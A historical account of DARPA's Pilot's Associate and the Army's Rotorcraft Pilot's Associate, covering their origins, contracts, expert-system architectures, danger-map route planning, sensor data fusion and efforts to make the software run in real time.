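# The Pilot's Associate, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate and early cockpit tasking aids

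## The two programmes and the cockpit problem they addressed

The Pilot's Associate and the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate were two US military research programmes that tried to give aircrews a software equivalent of an extra crew member. The Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, ran the first from 1986, for the pilot of a single-seat fighter. The Army ran the second in the 1990s, for the two-person crew of an attack and scout helicopter. Both programmes led to working software, but neither system went into service. The Air Force's contractors ran theirs in flight simulators, and the Army's flew on a modified Apache helicopter in 1999.

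### The overloaded crew

A fighter pilot alone in the cockpit has to fly, navigate, work the radar, watch the fuel, talk on the radio, look out for threats and use the weapons. By the early 1980s each of these jobs had its own electronics. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the research plan that led to the Pilot's Associate, describes a flow of data and messages that regularly overwhelmed pilots in combat, and control handles covered with dozens of switches, buttons and knobs. In DARPA's view, every component had a legitimate purpose, but engineers had added components faster than they had learned to connect a pilot to them. DARPA gave no workload measurements in this passage and treated the problem as common knowledge.

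Aviation engineers still saw it that way eight years later. *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a Lisbon symposium held by AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group, opens with an evaluation by Edward Gliatti of the Air Force's Wright Laboratories. Gliatti wrote that designers had added more complex electronics to counter more sophisticated threats, and that these electronics had increased an already heavy workload.

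In the same volume, Carl Lizza, Sheila Banks and Michael Whelan, also of the Wright Laboratory, describe a simulated mission that illustrates the problem. The pilot is to attack a column of tanks and crosses the front line at 200 feet and 450 knots (about 230 metres a second). The search radar of an unknown missile site comes on ahead, and the route has to change. Then a different target arrives by data link, and the route has to change again to keep hills between the aircraft and the known missile sites. The pilot needs the radar's high-resolution map mode to find the new target at long range, an infrared sensor closer in, and finally the missile's own sensor to hit it. Just after the launch, another unknown missile site appears, close enough to be dangerous. A trained pilot can manage any one of these steps, but they overlap, and nobody else is in the aircraft to take one over.

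A helicopter crew can split the work, but the two people then have to keep each other informed about who is doing what. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999), a paper on the Army programme by Miller of Honeywell and Matthew Hannen of Boeing, stresses the huge number of potential threats and the need to react fast. Sensors of the day could not detect some of those threats, such as small-arms fire. Miller also points out that the helicopter's sensors and pre-formatted data messages limited what the crew could know, and that Army doctrine and training covered most of what the crew would do. The aircraft usually held the necessary information already, so the difficulty was usually getting it to the right crew member within seconds.

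The cockpit displays made this harder. A multi-function display is a screen that can show any one of several "pages", such as a map, a sensor picture, the flight instruments or the state of the weapons. It saves panel space because one screen replaces many dials, but the crew has to call up the right page, and the other pages stay hidden. Each member of the Army crew had three such screens.

### What an associate is

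In 1983 DARPA proposed a solution it called a "personal associate". The simplest form would do routine chores, and would start some actions on its own if the pilot had arranged them beforehand. A more advanced form would do things a pilot could hardly do, such as spotting the faint early signs of a malfunction. DARPA imagined that each pilot would personally train an associate, for instance by telling it to reset the controls to a preferred sensitivity if enemy fire damaged a wing. The pilot and the associate would communicate by speech.

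The later and more careful term is *associate system*, meaning a set of aids that together act like a capable junior crew member. According to Miller, an associate system covers roughly the same breadth of activities as a human expert in the job, can take the initiative when necessary but generally follows the human's lead, and coordinates its work across everything going on at the time. Ordinary cockpit automation, however sophisticated, does not meet these criteria, because each device serves one function and has no representation of what the crew is trying to achieve. In the Army's helicopter, the Advanced Mission Equipment Package (AMEP) supplied conventional automation in the form of advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment. The Cognitive Decision Aiding System (CDAS) was the reasoning software that joined those separate aids into an associate. According to Boeing (1999),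 the pilot could accept or reject any action the system suggested.

In the 1980s the natural choice for such software was the *expert system*, a program that reasons from rules and facts taken from human specialists. DARPA gave the example of a person finding the way through a city with a map and landmarks. Turning that person's steps and rules of thumb into computer rules would produce an expert system for local navigation. The technique attracted the military because an expert system could explain how it reached a conclusion and its owners could change its rules quickly. To show why quick changes mattered, DARPA described a radar from a recent conflict. Enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and then split in four directions, and the radar's tracking program searched around the middle of the group and lost all four. The logical fix was simple, but programmers at home needed several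 days to write it, test it and get it to the field.

DARPA estimated that existing expert systems held about 2,000 rules on average and processed 50 to 100 of them a second. Monitoring a fighter's power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules, and the Pilot's Associate would have to process its rules perhaps 100 times faster than the technology of the time allowed.

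Several expert systems in one aircraft also need a way to share information. If one module infers that a missile site lies ahead, the route-planning module needs that information at once. A *blackboard* is a shared store where each module posts facts, goals and results for the others to read, so the modules don't need direct connections to one another. McDonnell's first design for the Pilot's Associate had a single blackboard for the whole system.

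The Army's system relied on a second kind of shared knowledge, the *task network*, a structured model of the tasks that crew and machine can perform and the conditions that start and end each one. The network was tailored to the planned mission before take-off. In flight, events and pilot actions switched tasks on and off, so the network tracked what the crew had finished, was doing and would probably do next. For example, when the sensors detected an unexpected enemy, this activated a task called Actions on Contact, which covers a helicopter crew's response to such a threat.

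### An early attempt in Illinois

The idea of a computer that shares a pilot's decisions was about ten years older than DARPA's plan. Chien, Davis and colleagues at the University of Illinois built such a program for the Air Force Avionics Laboratory, demonstrated it on 6 February 1975, and described it in *Computer-Aided Decision-Making for Flight Operations* (1975). It helped the pilot of a simulated single-seat, twin-jet fighter when equipment broke down. A human observer used a separate program, named Gremlin, to jam pumps and valves in the fuel system or start an engine fire. The decision program detected the failures, ranked them by urgency, chose a correction that the remaining equipment allowed, and checked whether it had worked.

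Chien and colleagues also required the program to recognise the pilot's actions and intentions and to act in concert with them. For this purpose, a "pilot model" followed the movements of the stick and thrust levers. The programs passed information through one shared database, a list of integers whose order and meaning the programmers had agreed.

That includes much of what the later associates had, on a smaller scale: situation assessment, planning, some notion of intent and a common store of data. The setting was far easier, though, because the simulated aircraft cruised below 10,000 feet with a simplified fuel system and did not come under fire.

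### DARPA's reason for a pilot's associate

DARPA took up the subject mainly to advance computing rather than to help pilots. Its Strategic Computing programme, set out in a plan dated 28 October 1983, ranged from microchips and parallel computers to machine vision, speech recognition and expert systems. The expected cost was about $600 million over five years, starting with $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986.

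Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, preferred to build the general technology and let the uses follow. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Washington would not pay for that. According to an account of the programme by the Good Science Project, a science-policy organisation, Cooper built the case around three military systems so that politicians could see what they were buying: the Pilot's Associate, a battle management system for the Navy and an autonomous land vehicle for the Army. DARPA wanted all three services involved and applications hard enough to "pull" the research along by requiring capabilities that computers did not yet have.

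Because of this origin, the Pilot's Associate aimed first to find out how artificial intelligence could help a fighter pilot make decisions, regardless of the size of the computer it needed. Fitting the result into an aircraft was a secondary aim, and the system later ran more slowly as a result.

According to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, the 1983 plan also described the associate only in the vaguest terms. DARPA then commissioned studies from Perceptronics and other companies, which settled its basic form as five cooperating expert systems, one each for mission planning, the state of the aircraft's own systems, situation assessment, tactics, and the interface with the pilot. Scientists and engineers at the Air Force Wright Aeronautical Laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, did most of the planning. One of them recalled the statement of work, which tells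 contractors what to deliver, as almost philosophical because it contained few detailed specifications. The Air Force also convened a board of leading AI researchers and a task force of experienced flight crews to guide the work.

### Contracts and money

The Pilot's Associate proper began in February 1986, when the sponsors chose two contractor teams to develop separate designs. Lockheed-Georgia led eight companies and universities, took the air-to-air role and received $13.2 million. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies, took the air-to-ground role and received $8.8 million. Both firms agreed to bear 50 per cent of the cost because, as Roland and Shiman explain, they expected the work to help them compete for the Advanced Tactical Fighter, a far more lucrative contract. The awards total $22 million, but it is not clear whether that sum includes the companies' half.

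*Contracts* (1990), a notice in a trade journal, records a later, smaller contract of $3.5 million from DARPA to McDonnell Douglas, the parent of McDonnell Aircraft, to expand a new cockpit system that would help fighter pilots make combat decisions faster. The notice is short, but its description fits the Pilot's Associate and its date fits the later part of the programme's first phase.

The teams started when Strategic Computing was short of money. Congress had cut funding for military research, and a deficit-reduction law of December 1985 cut it again. DARPA had planned to spend $150 million in fiscal 1986, but only about $104 million was effectively available. The budget for new computer architectures was cut most, from nearly $40 million in January 1986 to less than $25 million in August. The Pilot's Associate expected to get its fast parallel computers from that part of the programme.

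Some twenty months after the fighter programme began, Merkel's *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate* (1987) was already discussing how the same technology might serve a helicopter crew. The Army's own programme, managed by its Aviation Applied Technology Directorate at Fort Eustis, Virginia, came later and was considerably larger. Miller, Boeing and Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* all put the contract at $80 million. Miller called the programme the Army's largest research and development commitment of the time. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to provide smarts for helicopter program* (1999) called it "one of the Army's largest technology demonstration projects", which is probably the safer description.

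Miller described a five-year contract, but Aviation Week reported the end of its "sixth and final year", so the work most likely overran by a year. If the sixth year ended in 1999, after the flight tests, the work began around 1993.

The prime contractor's name also changes, though the contract seems to have stayed with the same helicopter business. Esquibel, Swinsick and Arthur wrote *A Mid-Point Evaluation Of The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate* for McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Systems and the Army. Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and accounts from 1999 name Boeing, at Mesa, Arizona, as the prime contractor. So one corporate family led both the air-to-ground half of the fighter programme and all of the helicopter programme.

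Lockheed also worked on both programmes. Lockheed Martin Federal Systems in Owego, New York, developed decision-aiding software for the helicopter. Honeywell in Minneapolis worked on the Cockpit Information Manager (CIM), the part of CDAS that estimated the crew's intent, allocated tasks and arranged the displays. The other members of Boeing's team were Associate Systems, Kaiser Electronics, Allied Signal, Raytheon Texas Instruments Systems and a second Lockheed Martin laboratory, in Camden, New Jersey.

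### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 1975 | University of Illinois demonstrates its decision aid for a simulated fighter | Chien and colleagues |
| 28 October 1983 | DARPA issues the Strategic Computing plan | DARPA |
| 1985–1986 | Air Force describes the planned system and runs proof-of-concept studies | Roland and Shiman |
| February 1986 | Pilot's Associate begins, with teams under Lockheed and McDonnell | Roland and Shiman |
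| March 1988 | Lockheed's first major demonstration | Good Science Project |
| June 1988 | McDonnell's Demonstration 2 | AGARD |
| November 1989 | Lockheed's next demonstration | Good Science Project |
| October 1990 | Scheduled date of McDonnell's Demonstration 3 | AGARD |
| About 1993 | Army's helicopter contract begins (inferred from its length) | Aviation Week |
| February–March 1998 | Army crews fly full-mission simulations at Mesa | Miller |
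| Summer 1999 | Boeing and the Army unveil the system and fly it at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona | Boeing |

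## How the associates assessed threats and planned routes

In both associates, broadly, some modules first assessed conditions outside and inside the aircraft, others then turned those assessments into plans, and an interface module presented the results to the crew. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, group the fighter's five expert systems into two assessors (Situation Assessment and System Status), two planners and the pilot interface. The Tactics Planner responded to immediate threats, and the Mission Planner handled their effect on the plan the pilot had taken off with.

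A prototype from Boeing's Seattle division had similar parts. *Pilots's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) describes a situation assessor, a mission planner and an "integration controller" that supplied a fourth program, which managed the information in the cockpit. The four programs ran both separately and together with an engineering flight simulator.

McDonnell's team built its modules in stages, and the early versions were much more limited than their names suggest. In Demonstration 2X, planned for February 1989 as a recovery from the slow Demonstration 2, Situation Assessment considered only ground threats. For each missile site, it inferred whether the radar was searching or tracking, how soon the aircraft would come within reach and when the site could first shoot, and then it ranked the sites. System Status monitored only the fuel.

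By Demonstration 3, System Status had simple models of seven resources: navigation, fuel, flight dynamics, sensors, weapons, countermeasures and signature (how easily an enemy can detect the aircraft). Each model showed whether the resource was usable or had failed. The module was originally also supposed to help work out how to recover from a failure.

### The danger map and the search for a route

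McDonnell's team merged the mission and tactics planners into one module, which planned routes over a *danger map*, a flat map with a danger value for every point. The value combined the lethality of the known threats with intervisibility, meaning whether a threat had a clear line of sight to that point. A valley near a missile site could therefore count as safer than an exposed ridge further away.

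The map assumed the aircraft stayed at 200 feet. This kept the calculation manageable, but a pilot who climbed to clear a hill could come into view of sites the map showed as blocked. In Demonstration 2X, the team computed the danger maps before the simulation started, which took several minutes. Some of the missile sites in that mission were supposed to be unknown to the aircraft, so the team presumably had to prepare maps for them in advance. For Demonstration 3, Situation Assessment updated the map during the flight.

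To find a path across the map, the planner used A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search method. For each point *n*, A* adds two numbers:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from *n* to the goal. The search continues from the point with the lowest g(n) + h(n). If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete path A* selects has the lowest cost.

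In a small example, an aircraft starts at B1 and its target is at B4. The table gives the danger in each square. All the numbers in the example are invented.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 (start) | 5 | 8 | 0 (target) |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The aircraft can move up, down or sideways. Entering a square adds 1 to the route's total for distance, plus the danger in that square. The estimate *h* is the number of moves left to the target, ignoring danger, so it can never be too high.

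From B1 the search can go to A1 or C1, each with a total of 1 + 4 = 5, or to B2, with a total of 6 + 2 = 8. A1 leads to A2, with a total of 3 + 3 = 6. C1 leads to C2, with a total of 2 + 3 = 5, so the search tries the lower route first. But C3 costs 4 to enter, which raises the total to 6 + 2 = 8. The search goes back to A2 and continues through A3 and A4, each with a total of 7, to the target. The upper route costs 7, the lower one 8 and the straight line 16. The search never continues from B2 or C3, because any path through them must cost at least 8.

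McDonnell's planner ran A* at two levels. A coarse search over the whole danger map chose the waypoints, the main points along the route. It also chose where the radar would map the target in detail and where the attack run would begin. A finer search then found a path from each waypoint to the next.

Searching a coarse grid first can save a lot of computation. To use invented sizes again, a square 100 kilometres on a side contains a million cells of 100 metres but only 400 cells of 5 kilometres. However, the coarse search may choose a waypoint that a closer look at the terrain would have ruled out. Even if each search finds the best path on its own grid, the combined route may not be the best overall.

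Once the path was fixed, a resource planner allocated fuel and speed so that the aircraft would reach the target at a set time. For example, an aircraft flying at 450 knots reaches a target 100 kilometres away in about seven minutes and twelve seconds. If a safer route adds 10 kilometres, the aircraft has to fly at about 495 knots to arrive at the same time, and it will normally burn more fuel. Because this step came after the route search, the search seems not to have weighed fuel against danger.

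During flight, a monitor compared the aircraft's fuel, speed and position with the plan. In Demonstration 2X it could detect a harmful deviation, but the team had not yet written the replanning code to respond to it. The team also did not test the planner against dense defences, which could have slowed the A* search considerably.

### Avoid or evade

McDonnell's team used a simulated attack on the tank column for Demonstration 2X. In the scenario, when the first unknown missile site switches on its search radar, Situation Assessment infers the radar's state and how long the aircraft has before it comes within the site's reach. A spatial database then calculates which parts of the planned route cross the area the site threatens and marks them.

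McDonnell added a module called the System Executive, which recognised problem events such as a change of target, set goals for dealing with them and monitored whether the other modules achieved those goals. The software also inferred goals from the pilot's actions in the cockpit.

The planner then chose whether to avoid the site or evade it, depending mainly on how far away it was. If the site was far enough away to avoid, the planner went back to the coarse search, replanned the approach, the attack and the way home as necessary, then recalculated fuel and speed. To evade a close site, it kept the waypoints and replanned only the threatened parts of the route, because the aircraft needed a way out quickly.

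In the mission, the threat site near the front line was far enough away to avoid. The second site appeared when the aircraft was already inside its lethal radius, so the planner produced a short escape route.

In the invented grid, the best response to a new threat depends on how far away the aircraft is. Suppose a new site raises the danger at A3 from 1 to 6. If the aircraft is still at B1, the upper route now costs 12 and the lower route costs 8, so it should switch to the lower route. If it has already reached A2, carrying on costs 9 and turning back to take the lower route costs 10, so it should carry on.

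The only tactical decision in Demonstration 2X was whether to avoid or evade. For Demonstration 3, the team added a countermeasure planner, which produced a series of manoeuvres and marked the points at which to use jammers or release decoys. The team also added an attack planner with templates for standard ways of delivering weapons, including attacks by two aircraft together. Because the attack planner adapted a template to the situation instead of building each attack from scratch, it could compare alternatives quickly, but only those that resembled one of its templates.

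Lockheed's Tactics Planner also used stored plans. Keith Levi of Honeywell and four colleagues explain one of them in Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a 1990 workshop in Germany. The plan is for when a missile site's radar is tracking the aircraft. Some radars measure motion by the Doppler effect, the change in frequency when an object moves towards or away from them. An aircraft that stays at a constant distance produces no such change, so the pilot flies a circle around the site, keeping it at a right angle to the aircraft's nose.

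The program reduced this to two rules. A selection rule proposed the manoeuvre when the site's radar was in tracking mode. An execution rule suggested a new heading whenever the site was too far from the right angle. In a version that Levi's group generated automatically, the margin was 7.5 degrees. The program kept checking until the radar went back to searching.

The engineers left all the reasoning about Doppler radar out of these rules so that the program could respond in time. As a result, the planner could advise a turn but not explain it. This was a loss, because DARPA had been attracted to expert systems partly because they could explain their conclusions. Levi's group suggested keeping the full reasoning in a separate system for training pilots.

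### When a plan's assumptions fail

Planning a route to a target means assuming that the missile sites are where the map shows them, that the sensors work and that there is enough fuel. In Demonstration 3, McDonnell's team made such assumptions part of the software. Like the Army's later system, the associate represented a plan as a task network, with some tasks in a fixed order and others running at the same time. Each task also included information on how to carry it out and what could go wrong.

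An *exception* was an event that could significantly affect a current or planned task. Situation Assessment raised one when a change outside the aircraft, such as a threat appearing on the route, broke an assumption behind the plan. System Status raised one when equipment failed. A plan monitor then predicted which remaining steps the exception would affect.

Suppose the infrared sensor fails on the way to the target. System Status marks it as failed, which breaks an assumption of the attack plan. The software first tries to handle this exception within the affected task, perhaps by using another sensor. If it can't, it passes the exception up to the larger task, where the planner can look for a different attack. Small problems therefore didn't force the associate to replan the whole mission.

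An exception that reached the top of the network meant that a goal of the whole system was in danger, and the central part of the System Executive took over. It drew up a response plan made of tasks for the other modules. It could change a task's importance or deadline, set how complete a solution had to be and how often a module reported, and direct the assessors to a particular part of the problem. If time was short, for instance, it could accept a rougher route sooner. (How the team made all this run quickly enough is a separate story.)

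The working version did less than this design called for. Demonstration 3 focused on the attack on the target, so the planner replanned only that part of the mission. The team also postponed the part of the System Executive that would have divided computing resources among the modules.

### Building the helicopter's picture of the battlefield

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had to combine many more reports before it could plan. Different sensors often detected the same vehicle, other aircraft sent reports by radio, and the crew could enter their own sightings. The data fusion module merged these reports into one list of objects. According to *Data Fusion for the Apache Longbow* (Jameson, Stoneking and colleagues, 2005), the module handled up to 200 objects and 14 types of sensor in real time. The paper comes from the Lockheed Martin laboratory that built the module.

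Fusion went through five steps, which Jameson and colleagues illustrate with radar data on moving vehicles:

1. The software aligned the reports in time, because a vehicle may have moved since the last sighting.
2. It divided the battlefield into separate areas, so that it compared only objects near one another.
3. It scored how well each new report matched each object already on the list.
4. It chose the best set of matches for the area as a whole.
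5. It updated each matched object with a Kalman filter, a method that combines a prediction with a new measurement according to how reliable each is.

The scoring in step 3 compared position, speed, vehicle type and whether the vehicle was friendly. The software arranged vehicle types in a tree, from "land" or "air" at the top down to particular models, and gave each branch a level of confidence. In one example, one sensor reports a tracked vehicle and another reports an air-defence vehicle. By combining the two reports, the software can narrow the choice to four tracked air-defence models: the ZSU-23, 2S-6, SA-13 and SA-15.

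This depended heavily on good sensors, as the laboratory found when it later adapted the software to the standard Apache Longbow. Almost none of the aircraft's sensors reported when they had taken a measurement or how large the error might be. Most also reported at irregular times, although the software was originally designed for regular reports. The engineers had to assume a typical error for each sensor. They also treated radar sightings as out of date after about 30 seconds, because pilots did not trust older ones.

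One of the Apache's sensors, the radio frequency interferometer, could identify an enemy radar and its direction but not its distance. This was a serious gap for planning because the crew's options for dealing with a threat depend largely on how far away it is. Jameson and colleagues wrote software that combined bearings taken over time and estimated the distance from the point where they crossed.

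### The helicopter's assessors and six planners

In CDAS, the helicopter's reasoning software, an external assessment module examined the battlefield and targets and evaluated what they meant for the mission's goals. An internal assessment module did the same with the equipment that monitored the aircraft's health. As Miller describes it, six planners then used these assessments to make suggestions in real time, with one planner each for the route, survivability, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance.

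The system updated its plans without waiting for the crew to ask. According to Boeing (1999), it continuously reassessed how the movements of friendly and enemy troops might affect the current route and mission plans. It also continuously planned reconnaissance and attack positions and coordinated the actions of the helicopters in a team. This description comes from the manufacturer on the day of the public unveiling and includes no assessment of how good the plans were.

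The Warfighter's Associate, a later system that Boeing developed for the Apache, suggests how the work of planning routes and attacks may have been divided. According to Jameson and colleagues, its route planner turned a few general waypoints into a detailed route that took account of terrain, time and fuel. A separate route assessor kept checking that route for exposure to threats, speed limits, low fuel and likely delays. An attack planner used tactical rules of thumb to choose a firing position.

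The Army's contractors could also draw on earlier work on helicopter routes. *An integrated on-board route planner for helicopter applications* (Male, Robinson and colleagues, 1992) describes a program that IBM integrated on a Black Hawk. The operator entered waypoints and known threats, and the program calculated turning points that kept clear of the threats. Another system then worked out the precise low-level path. IBM did this work in Owego, New York, where Lockheed Martin later developed software for the associate, but it isn't clear whether any of the planner was reused.

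### Why modules could disagree

Dividing the work among specialised modules made each one easier to build, but one module's sensible advice could contradict another's. For example, Lockheed's manoeuvre against a Doppler radar keeps the aircraft at a constant distance from the missile site, while the mission plan requires progress towards the target. At 450 knots, each minute of circling takes about 14 kilometres of flying. There are therefore good grounds both for the Tactics Planner to recommend the turn and for the Mission Planner to recommend against it.

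The helicopter's six planners could conflict in similar ways. The reconnaissance planner might choose a ridge with a good view of the enemy, but the enemy could also see the helicopter there, so a survivability planner would choose the hollow behind it. Turning on the radar may improve the picture of the battlefield but also reveal the helicopter's position.

Modules could also disagree because their knowledge differed. Levi's group noted that the fighter's modules shared much of their knowledge but often represented it and reasoned about it differently. The knowledge also came from several professions. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) lists human-factors specialists, psychologists and engineers among the people whose expertise the system needed.

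Even within the Tactics Planner, different engineers wrote the same plan noticeably differently, and Levi's group expected that the same engineer would also write it differently on different days. In the plan for the Doppler manoeuvre, an engineer forgot to pass the missile site's identifying number to the pilot interface, and the fault went unnoticed for a long time. Levi's group wanted a program to generate such plans from a common model of aircraft and radars and a single example of a pilot flying the manoeuvre in a simulator. This would have made the plans more consistent, but by 1990 the group had applied the method only to simple cases and did not know whether it would scale up.

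Both programmes were designed to limit these conflicts. McDonnell's merged planner chose a single response to each missile site, and the System Executive could rank competing tasks and keep the software's goals consistent with the pilot's. That consistency required a way to recognise the pilot's goals, such as a plan-goal graph, which links goals to the plans that can achieve them. In the helicopter, two shared stores held the software's current assessment of the world and of the crew's tasks. Sharing this information prevents the planners from working with different pictures of the battlefield, but it doesn't determine how much danger to accept for a better view.

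For at least one such decision, the helicopter showed the crew the reasons for its advice. When the crew decided to attack, the system recommended a combat position and scored that position on nine of the Army's standard criteria. Miller attributes this recommendation to the AMEP, the helicopter's conventional equipment, so it may not have depended on the associate software. The separate scores let the crew see a position's strengths and weaknesses, and reject it if they weighed them differently.

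## Making the Pilot's Associate run fast enough

Advice in a cockpit must arrive in time for the pilot to act on it. If the aircraft will come within reach of a missile site in ten seconds, an escape route that takes a minute to compute is useless. The Pilot's Associate teams therefore compared their computing time with the time that passed in the simulated flight. At a ratio of 6:1, one minute of flight takes six minutes of computing. A system runs in real time only if its ratio is 1:1 or lower.

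"Real time" meant different things for aircraft electronics and for people. Participants in a 1990 workshop, whose proceedings Wright Laboratory published, noted that electronics may have to update 30 times a second, while people work on a scale of one or two seconds. Thirty updates a second leave about 33 milliseconds for each calculation, so a module that only advises the pilot may have 30 to 60 times as long.

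In the programme's first phase, each contractor had two numbered demonstrations, Demonstrations 2 and 3. McDonnell added Demonstration 2X between them. The dates and figures below come from AGARD, Wright Laboratory and the Good Science Project.

| Demonstration | Date | Scope | Computing time for one minute of flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed, Demonstration 2 | March 1988 | A narrow part of a realistic mission | About 6 minutes |
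| McDonnell, Demonstration 2 | June 1988 | One of six mission segments fully integrated | About 2 hours |
| McDonnell, Demonstration 2X | Scheduled for February 1989 | Rebuilt system, with a goal of three segments | 1 minute, with danger maps computed beforehand |
| Lockheed, Demonstration 3 | November 1989 | A more complicated mission | About 6 minutes |
| McDonnell, Demonstration 3 | Scheduled for October 1990 | Finding and attacking the target | No ratio reported |

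### Lockheed stays at six to one

In March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to compute a 30-minute mission. According to the Good Science Project, the sponsors did not consider this behind schedule. Much of the software was not running on the most powerful machines available, and the planners expected to move it to parallel computers from DARPA's research by about 1990.

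The mission was also easier than a real one. Carl Lizza and three colleagues explain in the Wright Laboratory proceedings that Lockheed chose the mission's events to show the system's breadth, but not necessarily its depth. A longer mission with the usual range of events could have produced a worse ratio.

For the demonstration of November 1989, Lockheed's team rewrote programs in faster languages and moved some of the expert systems to faster machines. It also made the task harder by giving the system less perfect sensor data. This was almost certainly the Demonstration 3 that Lizza's group describes, which completed the first phase, since the second phase began early in 1990. The mission was more complicated and the modules had more knowledge, but the software still needed about six times real time. The extra work had presumably used up the gain in speed.

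Neither demonstration tested the partnership between pilot and machine very hard. Lizza's group noted that both required little action from the pilot, even though the missions were difficult.

### Why McDonnell's first system was so slow

McDonnell's team wrote its software for a massively parallel computer that did not exist, in which many processors would share one memory. The engineers expected to have this machine by the end of the second phase. The plan suited Strategic Computing's aim of spurring hardware research.

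The choice also had some technical support. A rule in an expert system has a condition and an action, and the program finds the rules that apply by comparing their conditions with the facts in its memory. Lizza, Banks and Whelan, in the AGARD proceedings, cite studies which found that this pattern matching made up 70 to 90 per cent of a rule-based system's operations. A massively parallel computer could check many conditions at once, so the team wrote every part of the system as very small rules, including some procedures that would normally be a simple list of steps.

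In the meantime, the software had to run on a microVAX and six Explorers, which were computers designed for the AI programming language LISP. The team used a commercial toolkit called ART to write and run the rules. Since the seven machines shared no memory, the software imitated the single blackboard by copying each change to all the other modules.

The modules also had to stay synchronized. The flight simulation advanced by one "tick", every module worked through its pending rules and sent out the changes, and then the cycle repeated. If five modules finished in one second and a sixth took ten, the first five would wait nine seconds. The team had also largely kept the software's existing modules when it spread the work over the machines, which overloaded some processors.

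The small rules added matching work because each could carry out only one action. For example, a new missile site may require the software to mark the map, warn the pilot and request another route. One large rule could check for the site once and then do all three, whereas three small rules each have to check for it. If the order matters, the program also has to match extra facts, called control tokens, which show that the previous step is finished. A massively parallel machine could have done much of this extra matching at the same time.

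ART's more advanced features also used time and memory. The team stored most of its data in schemas, which are structured descriptions arranged in a hierarchy. For planning, it used viewpoints, which keep sets of assumptions separate so that a program can explore several possible futures. Both are convenient for programmers, but they slowed every step.

The engineers discovered how serious this was only when they first assembled the whole system for Demonstration 2. Until then they had concentrated on detailed design and small prototypes. At 120:1, a 30-minute mission would have taken 60 hours, compared with three hours on Lockheed's system. This made the system almost impossible to test and debug, and only one of the six mission segments had fully integrated software.

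It's doubtful that the missing computer would have solved the problem. If matching takes a share *p* of the running time and *n* processors divide that work perfectly, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Even with an unlimited number of processors, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of time spent on matching. The limit is about 3.3 if matching takes 70 per cent of the time, and 10 if it takes 90 per cent. To get from 120:1 to 1:1 by speeding up the matching alone, matching would have to take more than 99 per cent of the time. This bound is rough, because a real parallel machine would have avoided some of the copying between computers and might have sped up other work too. But the studies the team relied on don't support expecting a hundredfold gain from faster matching.

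### The rebuilt system

After Demonstration 2, the team timed the system and worked out which design decisions had slowed it down. The team then had five months to rebuild the communications and control software and rewrite much of the code in the individual modules.

The new design used a few processors instead of a great many. The team replaced the small rules with knowledge sources, larger blocks of expertise that respond to particular events on the blackboard. It also stopped using viewpoints, cut down on schemas and wrote more of the software as ordinary procedures. The modules no longer had to wait for one another at each tick. Each kept its own local blackboard, updated the shared one when it had new information, and received requests as goals. A priority list set the order of work.

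The engineers tested each version in a laboratory simulation on a graphics workstation before moving it to a full cockpit. The cockpit stood in a 40-foot dome with a detailed view of the outside world, so the team could see how the system behaved in something like combat. For Demonstration 2X, the goal was to complete the first three mission segments at 10:1, or ten times slower than real time. The system ran in real time.

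Some of that speed came from giving the system less computing work. Lizza, Banks and Whelan called it a "functional skeleton" that relied on danger maps computed beforehand, with most of the pilot interface's functions existing only in outline. They concluded that the only credible claim was an impressive improvement on Demonstration 2. The team changed the architecture and reduced the computing work at the same time, so it isn't possible to say how much of the 120-fold improvement came from the new architecture.

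### Giving an acceptable answer in time

Meanwhile, McDonnell's team investigated how the complete associate might keep up in combat. The engineers thought it reasonable to assume that better hardware and software would not make the system fast enough for full real-time operation. It therefore had to be able to drop a task when a more important one came up, and its performance had to decline gradually when it was overloaded.

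The team compared three types of computer architecture and chose a medium-sized parallel system whose parts could run independently. It also assessed fourteen software techniques and selected *focus of attention* and *control reasoning* for its prototypes.

Focus of attention means designing the software to switch quickly to a new problem. The first prototype sorted incoming events into several channels and processed the channels in order of priority. It could therefore handle a missile launch before a routine position report that had arrived earlier.

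Control reasoning means using knowledge about deadlines, goals and the available computing power to decide which work to do and how to do it. The prototype continually gave each knowledge source one rating for importance and another for urgency, and combined them roughly like this:

priority = (a × importance) + (b × urgency)

The weights *a* and *b* depended on the scheduler's current goal. In an invented example, improving the attack plan scores 9 for importance and 2 for urgency, while dealing with a fuel warning scores 5 and 8. If both weights are 0.5, the fuel warning comes first, with 6.5 against 5.5. If importance has a weight of 0.8 and urgency 0.2, the attack plan comes first, with 7.6 against 5.6.

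This determined the order of the work, but the first prototype had no clear framework for organising the associate's problem-solving. The second came closer to the actual system. It ran a scenario with three situations that required different timing, and it could choose knowledge sources and allocate time to each to meet a deadline. It was supposed to produce the best response if there was enough time, and an acceptable one otherwise.

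If a full new route takes 12 seconds to compute and a short escape route takes three, the software should compute the full route when it has 40 seconds to spare. If it has only eight, it should compute the escape route, because the full route, though better, would arrive too late.

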